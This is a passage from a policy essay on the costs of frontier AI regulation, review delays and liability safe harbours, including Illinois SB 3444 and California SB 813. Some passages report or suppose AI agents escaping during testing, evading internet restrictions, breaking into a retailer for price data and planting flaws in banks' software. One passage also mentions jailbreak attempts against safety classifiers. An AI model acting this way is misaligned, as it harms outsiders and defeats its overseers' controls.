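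Drug approval is a high-end comparison for these costs. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen estimated in 2016 that each approved drug costs its maker about $2.6 billion, including spending on drugs that fail. Wouters and colleagues used public accounts and put the median at about $1 billion in 2020. Much of the money in these estimates goes to research the company would need anyway, and nearly half of the higher estimate is the cost of tying up money for years. Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the main trials behind FDA approvals alone had a median cost of $19 million each. Evidence at that price would add about 1% to the cost of a $2 billion AI project.

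The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as grading students, affect many more companies, and their cost is more disputed. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the cost at €100–500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, plus another 2–5% for verification. The Center for Data Innovation (2021), a think tank, claimed it would exceed €30 billion. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by researchers who had worked on the Commission's supporting study, explains the difference. The think tank had apparently taken the 17% cost for a company that met none of the requirements and applied it to all AI investment. CEPS expected only about 10% of AI systems to be high-risk, which by itself would cut €30 billion to €3 billion.

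The cost table in the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* allows €6,000–7,000 to make one application comply, but it leaves out the cost of a quality management system (formal procedures for building and checking a company's products). CEPS estimates that a company without one would spend another €193,000–330,000 to set it up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff excluded this cost because most companies making AI systems already have such a system, which is more plausible for medical device makers than for start-ups.

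Estimates of the savings from weaker rules deserve similar caution. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) claims a package covering AI and other digital rules could save companies up to €5 billion by 2029. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the estimates behind the package one-sided because other effects could outweigh the savings.

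### Paying the reviewers

Collecting safety documents costs a government much less than judging them. California's justice department expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to enforce SB 53, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). That estimate seems to predate amendments that assigned incident reports to another agency.

By contrast, a proposed California initiative would have created a commission that could delay increases in AI capability. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Developers would have paid for it through fees of up to 0.5% of their California revenue. A company with $6 billion in revenue there could have owed $30 million, perhaps enough to fund the whole commission. Taxpayers would have paid little directly, although the state could have lost tax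 revenue if developers moved their research elsewhere.

The FDA also relies on fees. In fiscal year 2025, it charged $4.3 million to review a new drug application with clinical data. A similar fee for a frontier model would hardly affect the decision to build one, and it might pay for enough reviewers to shorten the wait.

### What a delay costs

A developer with a revenue run rate of $65 billion earns about $1.25 billion a week, or $16 billion in 90 days. Delaying a new model for 90 days could cost it at most that much revenue, and the real loss would be far smaller because its existing models would keep selling. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, the delay would cost about $1.6 billion in sales, though the developer would save the cost of serving those customers. Some of them would buy from a rival instead, so society would lose less than the developer.

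In the running example, the release would earn $2 billion. Suppose better models will replace it one year after it is ready, even if it goes on sale late. A 90-day wait would then cost the developer about a quarter of its earnings, or $500 million. If the wait instead shifted the full year of sales back by 90 days, the developer would lose only the use of the money for that time, which is worth about $50 million at 10% a year. The higher figure is more realistic when competitors are moving quickly.

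A delay also hurts customers, because many would have paid more than the price for the new model. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI had given Americans about $97 billion of value in 2024 beyond what they paid for it. That estimate covers the value of having these tools at all, while a delay denies users only the improvement over the models they already have. If users of the new model would gain another $2 billion over the year, the delay would cost them about $500 million.

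Medicine offers good evidence that faster review can be valuable. After Congress introduced drug-review fees in 1992, the FDA hired more reviewers and made decisions sooner. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved 140,000–310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. The FDA still required the same kind of trials, so the finding supports hiring more reviewers rather than asking for less evidence.

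### Safeguards that make the product worse

A review may also lead a developer to add safeguards that make its product slower or less useful. In early 2025, Anthropic reported on classifiers that screen requests and answers for help with dangerous weapons. In its tests, they cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's restrictions from 86% to 4.4%, but they also increased computing costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A later version cost much less to run. Legitimate specialists, such as virologists, probably lose the most, because their questions look like an attacker's.

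Other safety work does little harm to the product or even improves it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 73.7% on a set of exams before the training that taught it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and 74.0% afterwards. Exams may miss some losses of ability, but these scores give no sign that safety training generally makes a model less capable.

### Is the review worth it?

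Suppose a review in the running example takes 90 days and costs $10 million. The review leads the developer to take the $300 million of precautions, which reduce the risk of disaster by 80%. The delay costs the developer and its users a combined $1 billion, and the safeguards make the product 5% less valuable for the rest of the year, which costs another $150 million. The total is $1.46 billion.

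| Risk without the review | Expected harm avoided | Cost of the review | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $0.04 billion | $1.46 billion | −$1.42 billion |
| 0.01% | $0.4 billion | $1.46 billion | −$1.06 billion |
| 0.05% | $2 billion | $1.46 billion | $0.54 billion |
| 0.1% | $4 billion | $1.46 billion | $2.54 billion |

The review's benefits exceed its cost if the risk is above about 0.037%. Cutting the wait to 30 days would reduce the total cost to about $830 million and the break-even risk to 0.021%. Making the paperwork free would barely change either figure.

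Counting users' benefits also raises the value of the release to $4 billion, so it would do more good than harm at any risk below 0.08%, instead of 0.04%. Regulators who ignored these benefits would block some useful models.

The value of the review depends as much on the 80% reduction as on the size of the risk. If the review led to precautions that removed only 20% of the danger, it would not pay for itself until the risk reached 0.15%, and at that level of risk it would be better to block the release. A slow review that rarely improves or stops a dangerous model would waste money even if the danger were real.

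### Do the rules favour large companies?

Compliance has large fixed costs, which weigh more on small companies. In The Future Society's estimates, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations takes 33 times as much investment as one trained with 10²⁴, but compliance costs only 1.7 times as much. Compliance therefore equals 1.34% of investment for the smaller model and 0.07% for the larger one. The European Commission also expected small companies with high-risk systems to face similar costs to large ones.

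Studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, suggest that such costs can harm competition. Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that the law led about a third of apps to leave Google's app store, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that left probably had few users, but the fall in new apps is harder to dismiss. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers a week after the law took effect, and that concentration among those suppliers rose by 17%. Both of these effects had faded by the end of 2018.

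The GDPR applies to companies of almost every size, whereas frontier AI laws mostly exempt small developers. The revenue thresholds in SB 53 ($500 million) and the FRONTIER Act ($5 billion) exclude most start-ups, and SB 53's main duties also apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A California Assembly analysis called SB 1047's duties "not onerous", partly because they covered only very expensive models.

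Among companies above these thresholds, fixed costs still favour the largest, but not by much. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a developer that earned $500 million, and less than 0.01% for one that earned $65 billion. Neither would be likely to abandon frontier AI because of the audit.

A long wait could do more damage to competition. An established developer can keep selling its old model while a regulator reviews the new one. A new company with only one model earns nothing during those 90 days but still has to pay its staff and lenders. It might spend $100 million waiting, which is 20 times the cost of the audit. Faster reviews for new entrants would help them, but would be hard to defend if their models were just as dangerous.

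### Rules that miss their target

An affordable rule is still a waste if it doesn't reduce the harm. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examined the four regimes American policymakers proposed most often.

| Regime | What developers must do | Practical problem | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish information about their systems | Some of the information may be impossible to collect | Burdens some companies more than others |
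| Registration | Tell the government about their models | The criteria may not track risk | Less independent evaluation |
| Licensing | Get permission to build or sell a model | One standard has to suit every use | Protects established companies |
| Auditing | Let someone check their systems | Uniform criteria and independent auditors are hard to find | High cost |

Guha and colleagues describe two ways these rules can go wrong. A rule may be poorly matched to the harm it is meant to prevent, which they call regulatory mismatch, or it may conflict with another aim of regulation.

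Guha and colleagues' main example of mismatch is biological weapons. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that chatbots could help untrained students plan a pandemic, but Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia. They also cite a smaller, specialised AI system that designed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours. A rule for large language models would not have covered that system. If a chatbot adds little to what an attacker can already find, controls on laboratories and suppliers might prevent more harm than licensing chatbots. But models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the comparison with Wikipedia is weak evidence about the latest ones.

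The aims of AI regulation can conflict. For example, a developer may need data about people's race to check whether its system discriminates, but privacy rules discourage collecting it. Requiring a system to explain its decisions can also make them less accurate. A law that only tells developers to make AI "trustworthy" leaves them to choose between these aims.

In a preprint of the article, Guha and colleagues warn against rushing into heavy regulation. They recommend incident reporting and better oversight of auditors, and advise against creating a single new agency for AI. Incident reports cost little and would help regulators target stricter rules, but they come too late to prevent the first disaster.

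### Red tape as a brake

People who think AI is advancing too fast see delay as a benefit of regulation, and some would welcome heavy rules even if the paperwork did nothing for safety. Drug regulation suggests that heavy rules could slow AI development. Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after Congress tightened approval in 1962. Critics replied that the decline had begun before the law and also happened in other countries, so the law probably caused only part of it.

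Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, supports restraint on AI development when safety requires it. He argues that safety research takes time, even if AI systems do most of it. He would make it illegal to proceed with a dangerous project until a neutral third party had certified a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight.

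His test for waiting another year is whether the delay would reduce the risk from AI by more than the other risks people face in the meantime. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and he assumes a 0.1% annual risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both dangers, delaying it for a year would be worthwhile if that cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. If that risk starts at 10%, cutting it to 8% would justify the delay. Cutting it only to 9.8% would not be enough for people who care solely about their own survival, but could be for someone mainly concerned with the future of humanity.

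So the argument for delay depends on how quickly safety improves. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would stop AI development over a risk of 1% or less without asking how quickly that risk would fall, or who demand something like a formal proof before development can continue. Red tape that only creates work for lawyers would fail his test, because it would bring all the harms of delay without making the next system any safer.

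One critic in an online discussion thinks the US government could slow AI development with lawyers and compliance officers, but doubts it would spare safety research. Researchers can learn only a limited amount about advanced systems without one to study. Pre-deployment rules may also delay a model's release without slowing development, because the developer can keep using the model internally to build its successor unless the rules cover internal use too.

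Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 offer some evidence about the cost of pre-deployment requirements. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. As far as public reports show, neither company estimated the cost. It was probably small at first, since both could keep selling their existing models, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after the hold on its largest run ended. The short pauses didn't ruin either company, but the companies chose the timing and length themselves, so the pauses are weak evidence about the cost of stopping for a year.

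The pauses also support the critics' case, because they interrupted safety work. Anthropic stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills. After an agent evaded internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and running of its most capable models. Testers can't learn much about how an agent uses tools if nobody may run it with them. Stopping these tests was sensible because they had harmed outsiders, but it shows how hard it is to halt dangerous work without also halting useful research.

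Another objection is that developers who hold back will lose their lead to less careful ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A 90-day wait could erase a lead of that size, unless the followers depend on copying the leader's releases. Carlsmith also worries about authoritarian governments catching up, about the concentration of power needed to enforce an international agreement, and about a sudden jump in capability when restrictions end.

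But he doubts that racing is inevitable. In his example, there is a 50% risk of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Racing reduces the risk by 10 percentage points if the rival is certain to race, but increases it by 40 points if the rival is willing to wait. Each country would therefore prefer to wait as long as it believed the other would. A government that thinks AI is safe would race anyway, and one that can't verify what its rival is doing may race out of fear.

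Carlsmith would restrict development in stages, with safety standards for each new level of capability, while allowing alignment research to continue. OpenAI's August pause was closer to this approach than its September pause, because the August pause targeted training for deployment and presumably left more room for testing.

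## Should meeting the safety rules reduce liability?

A developer that has paid for tests and audits, and waited for the results, may want protection from lawsuits in return. Legislators can treat compliance with safety rules in three main ways. They can give it no weight, so a victim's claim goes ahead as if the rules didn't exist. They can let a jury weigh it as evidence of care, alongside the other evidence. Or they can make the rules a safe harbour, so that compliance bars the claim. American negligence law generally takes the second approach, so a jury can still find a company careless even if it obeyed the relevant statutes.

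### A precaution the rules leave out

Whether compliance reduces liability matters most for precautions that the rules don't require. Suppose the rules leave out the $300 million of precautions in the running example, which would cut the risk of disaster from 0.1% to 0.02%. The developer knows the risk and is worth $800 billion. After a disaster, victims would sue for negligence, and a court that ignored compliance would find the developer negligent for skipping the precautions.

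| Effect of compliance | Chance of losing the lawsuit without precautions | Gain without precautions | Gain with precautions | Does it take them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | $1.2 billion | $1.7 billion | Yes |
| Evidence that persuades half of juries | 50% | $1.6 billion | $1.7 billion | Yes |
| Evidence that persuades four juries in five | 20% | $1.84 billion | $1.7 billion | No |
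| Bars the claim | 0% | $2 billion | $1.7 billion | No |

If compliance is only evidence in the developer's favor, the precautions save it money when it expects to lose in court more than 37.5% of the time. But if compliance bars the claim, even a $1 million precaution isn't worth buying to avoid liability. Shavell made this objection in general terms, arguing that if compliance protected companies from liability, none would do more than the rules required, even though regulators know too little to require every worthwhile precaution.

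A bar on liability does less damage if the rules already include every sensible precaution, and it can prevent waste. Suppose the $300 million bought a precaution that removed only 1% of the risk, or $50 million of expected harm. If half of juries would still blame the developer for leaving it out, buying it would save the developer $400 million in expected damages. The developer would then spend $300 million to prevent $50 million of expected harm, mainly to avoid being found liable.

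### Certification in return for protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a detailed exchange of this kind. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes independent verification. A government commission would license private bodies that had technical expertise and were independent of the industry. Each body would publish safety standards and audit its clients once a year. Developers could choose whether to join. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims for harm that customers caused by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

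The protection would not cover a model that escaped while its developer was using or testing it, so OpenAI could still face claims over the July attack on Hugging Face. Consumer-protection and civil-rights laws would also still apply. In the furniture retailer example, the developer would be protected if the employee had ordered the break-in, but apparently not if the agent had broken in despite sound instructions. An instruction to get the prices "whatever it takes" falls between these two cases, and a certified developer would have a strong reason to call it misuse.

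Ball mainly argues that AI resembles the telephone network or the electricity grid. A phone company doesn't compensate people whom its customers defraud by phone. An electricity company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a customer misuses the power. Since people use intelligence for almost everything, he thinks a court could call nearly any misuse of AI foreseeable. Judges and juries with no special expertise would then write the first safety standards, in whatever cases reached them. Victims would also tend to sue the richest company involved. His example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, regardless of its role.

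The telephone comparison is weaker than it looks, because a phone company only carries the fraudster's call, while a model can write the script and its developer can train it to refuse. Ball himself lists resistance to manipulation and monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only a frontier developer can take primary responsibility. Such responsibility is usually a reason to make the developer pay when it does those tasks badly.

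Ball's complaint about the cost of litigation is more convincing. He cites an estimate that 85% of the money in the federal programme for vaccine injuries reaches victims, a much larger share than in ordinary lawsuits. But that programme pays victims from a tax on each dose. His plan has no compensation fund, so someone harmed by a fraudster with no money might get nothing.

A voluntary scheme may also fail to attract the developers whose behaviour most needs to change, because those who underestimate the risk have the least reason to join. Suppose the disaster in the running example would come from a customer's misuse, and certification requires the $300 million of precautions. A developer that correctly put the risk at 0.1% would gain from joining, but it would have taken the precautions anyway under strict liability. A developer that wrongly put the risk at 0.01% would expect to lose only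 $80 million without protection, so it would refuse to join unless certification also saved it more than $220 million in everyday misuse claims.

Ball suggests that legislators could weaken the protection by limiting it to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage, or by replacing it with a rebuttable presumption. Under the presumption, courts would assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care until the victim showed otherwise. The threshold would preserve liability for the disasters that worry people most, but it would not address the judgment-proof problem.

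### Would certifiers compete to be strict or lenient?

Ball builds on the work of Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. Their *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposes that the government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators, which would compete to sell their services to the companies they regulate. Ideally, a regulator would win customers by finding a cheaper way to reach the same level of safety. Regulators are not supposed to compete on how far they achieve public goals. A later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), acknowledges that such markets won't work in all circumstances.

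Hadfield and Clark would make every regulated company choose a regulator, much as the FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire a licensed verifier. Ball would make participation voluntary and let each private body write its own standards, though he suggests lawmakers could set measurable targets once they had better data on incidents. Until then, a certifier could charge less by demanding less safety.

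Competition could still improve standards. A certifier might invent better tests or use AI agents to monitor its clients continuously. Continuous monitoring would help because some developers update their models almost weekly, so an annual audit can miss dozens of changes. Another certifier might specialise in models with published weights. Banks and hospitals might pay more for a model certified by a body known to be strict.

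But the protection itself gives developers a reason to choose lenient certifiers, because it is worth the same whichever certifier provides it. If a strict certifier requires the $300 million of precautions and a lenient one requires only $20 million of paperwork, the developer saves $280 million by choosing the lenient one. Ball's safeguard is to let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove protection from all its clients. Losing protection would cost this developer $800 million in expected damages, so the threat would make the strict certifier cheaper only if the chance of revocation was above 35%. The chance would have to be higher still if the developer lost protection only for later harms, because it could then move to another certifier.

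Ball calls this safeguard a blunt instrument. It would give developers a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. But with so few frontier developers, revoking one certifier's licence could expose much of the industry to lawsuits, so officials might hesitate to do it.

Credit-rating agencies faced a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere. A US government inquiry found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Having valuable reputations to protect didn't keep the agencies' standards high enough. Certifiers would have more reason to be careful if they had to put up money and lost it when a developer they had certified turned out to have ignored the certifier's standards.

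### Illinois's bill for the largest disasters

In February 2026, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a much simpler exchange in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, or SB 3444, would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". The bill defines these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model causes or materially enables. The harm must come either from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. SB 3444 therefore covered misalignment as well as misuse, unlike Ball's plan.

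To qualify, a developer had to meet three conditions:

- It had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It had published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
- It had published a report summarising its safety assessments when it released the model.

The protocol needed only a high-level summary of matters such as testing, risk thresholds and cybersecurity, and the developer could redact trade secrets. No official had to approve the protocol. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's code of practice or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. A developer that reasonably expected a new model to be no more dangerous than one it had already evaluated didn't need a new protocol or report.

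If the coding agent from the earlier safety case had planted flaws in banks' software and caused $5 trillion of damage, this protection would have meant that a developer that had met the conditions owed nothing, instead of everything it had. But if the agent had done $900 million of damage without seriously injuring anyone, the same developer could have faced full liability. Ball's threshold would do the opposite, protecting developers from the smaller claims and leaving them liable for the larger ones.

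Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reports that OpenAI supported SB 3444 and argued that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The company also hoped that state laws would shape a national framework. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI, and that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when its activities are highly dangerous. Weil objected that developers would get near-total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

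Critics are right that a developer can publish a plan and still be unsafe. A developer could honestly report that its tests were inconclusive, release the model and keep its protection unless a court found the decision reckless. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk, so a developer would also have had a reason not to investigate the risks too closely.

By mid-May, OpenAI had disavowed the liability provision and joined Anthropic in supporting a stricter bill, SB 315, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's bill record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended that bill's deadlines several times and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. As of early December, there was no public sign that it had moved since.

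Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the law that requires outside audits, on 6 July. Its "safe harbor" covers compliance with the state's rules and does not affect victims' claims. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a developer can comply by following a designated federal standard, as long as that standard is substantially equivalent and requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's. This spares developers from doing the same paperwork twice.

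### How California removed the protection

California's SB 813 was originally very similar to Ball's plan. Fathom sponsored the bill and expected to be one of the few organisations qualified to be a certifier. In the March 2025 version, certification was a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The defence protected both the developer of a certified system and businesses that used it.

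The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) illustrates the problem using the example of a company that notices serious safety faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on public roads anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer for negligence. The committee warned that businesses would have a reason not to examine certified products, because finding a danger could help prove that they had acted intentionally. Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group, argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good standards, and that victims should not lose their claims when the standards were poor.

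Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care that would help only developers. The bill then stalled in committee in May 2025, according to BillTrack50 (2025).

The version that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither protection. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. California chose the middle rule, which courts would probably have applied anyway. The law doesn't make a developer liable solely for failing to meet one of the new standards, but it also doesn't remove liability under other laws.

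A state agency has until 2028 to set up the system for designating auditors, and no developer has to use one, which leaves developers with little legal reason to volunteer for an audit. A favorable audit might help persuade a jury, but a critical one could help the victim prove that the developer knew about a fault. Customers who insist on an audit may provide a better incentive than the law does.

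### What happened with medical devices

American law already bars many injury claims over medical devices that the FDA has approved. A 1976 statute stops states from imposing safety requirements for devices that differ from the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court applied the statute to a catheter that had burst in Charles Riegel's artery. It held that he could not sue over the catheter's design and labelling, because a jury verdict in his favor would in effect impose a different requirement. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same one.

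The Court relied on how thorough the FDA's review was, since the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for full approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared through a quicker process. In that process, the agency spent about 20 hours on average and mainly checked whether a device was equivalent to an older one. The strength of the protection therefore depends on what the regulator has checked. SB 3444 would have given AI developers similar protection without any official review.

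A device can pass full approval and still have a dangerous fault. In 2007 Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis leads, wires that connect a defibrillator to the heart, because they could fracture. Doctors had implanted them in more than 200,000 patients. Federal courts dismissed patients' lawsuits under *Riegel*, though Medtronic later agreed to pay $268 million to settle thousands of claims. The public pays for some failures too. In 2017 government auditors found that Medicare had spent about $1.5 billion over ten years on patients who needed replacements for seven recalled or faulty heart devices. Pre-emption didn't cause all of that spending, but it makes such costs harder to recover from manufacturers.

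The FDA had approved the Sprint Fidelis as a change to an existing product, without requiring a new human trial. Such approvals are common. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim found in 2014 that the agency had approved 77 original applications for implanted heart devices since 1979, and more than 5,800 changes to those devices. AI models change much more often, so liability protection that carried over to each new version could soon cover a system that no reviewer had tested.

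Implants also provide a good argument for protecting some companies from liability. In the 1980s DuPont sold a small manufacturer Teflon for jaw implants, a few cents' worth for each one. When the implants failed and the manufacturer went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont. DuPont won nearly all the cases but stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. Galasso and Luo later found that suppliers' increased liability risk had greatly reduced innovation in implants. In 1998 Congress protected companies that supply only materials or parts for implants, but left manufacturers liable.

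This supports Ball's worry about suing the richest company in the chain, but DuPont had no control over the design of the implants. A frontier developer trains the model, chooses its safeguards and can often monitor its use, so it is usually more like the implant manufacturer. The comparison with DuPont fits better when a customer has removed the safeguards and the developer had no practical way to stop it.
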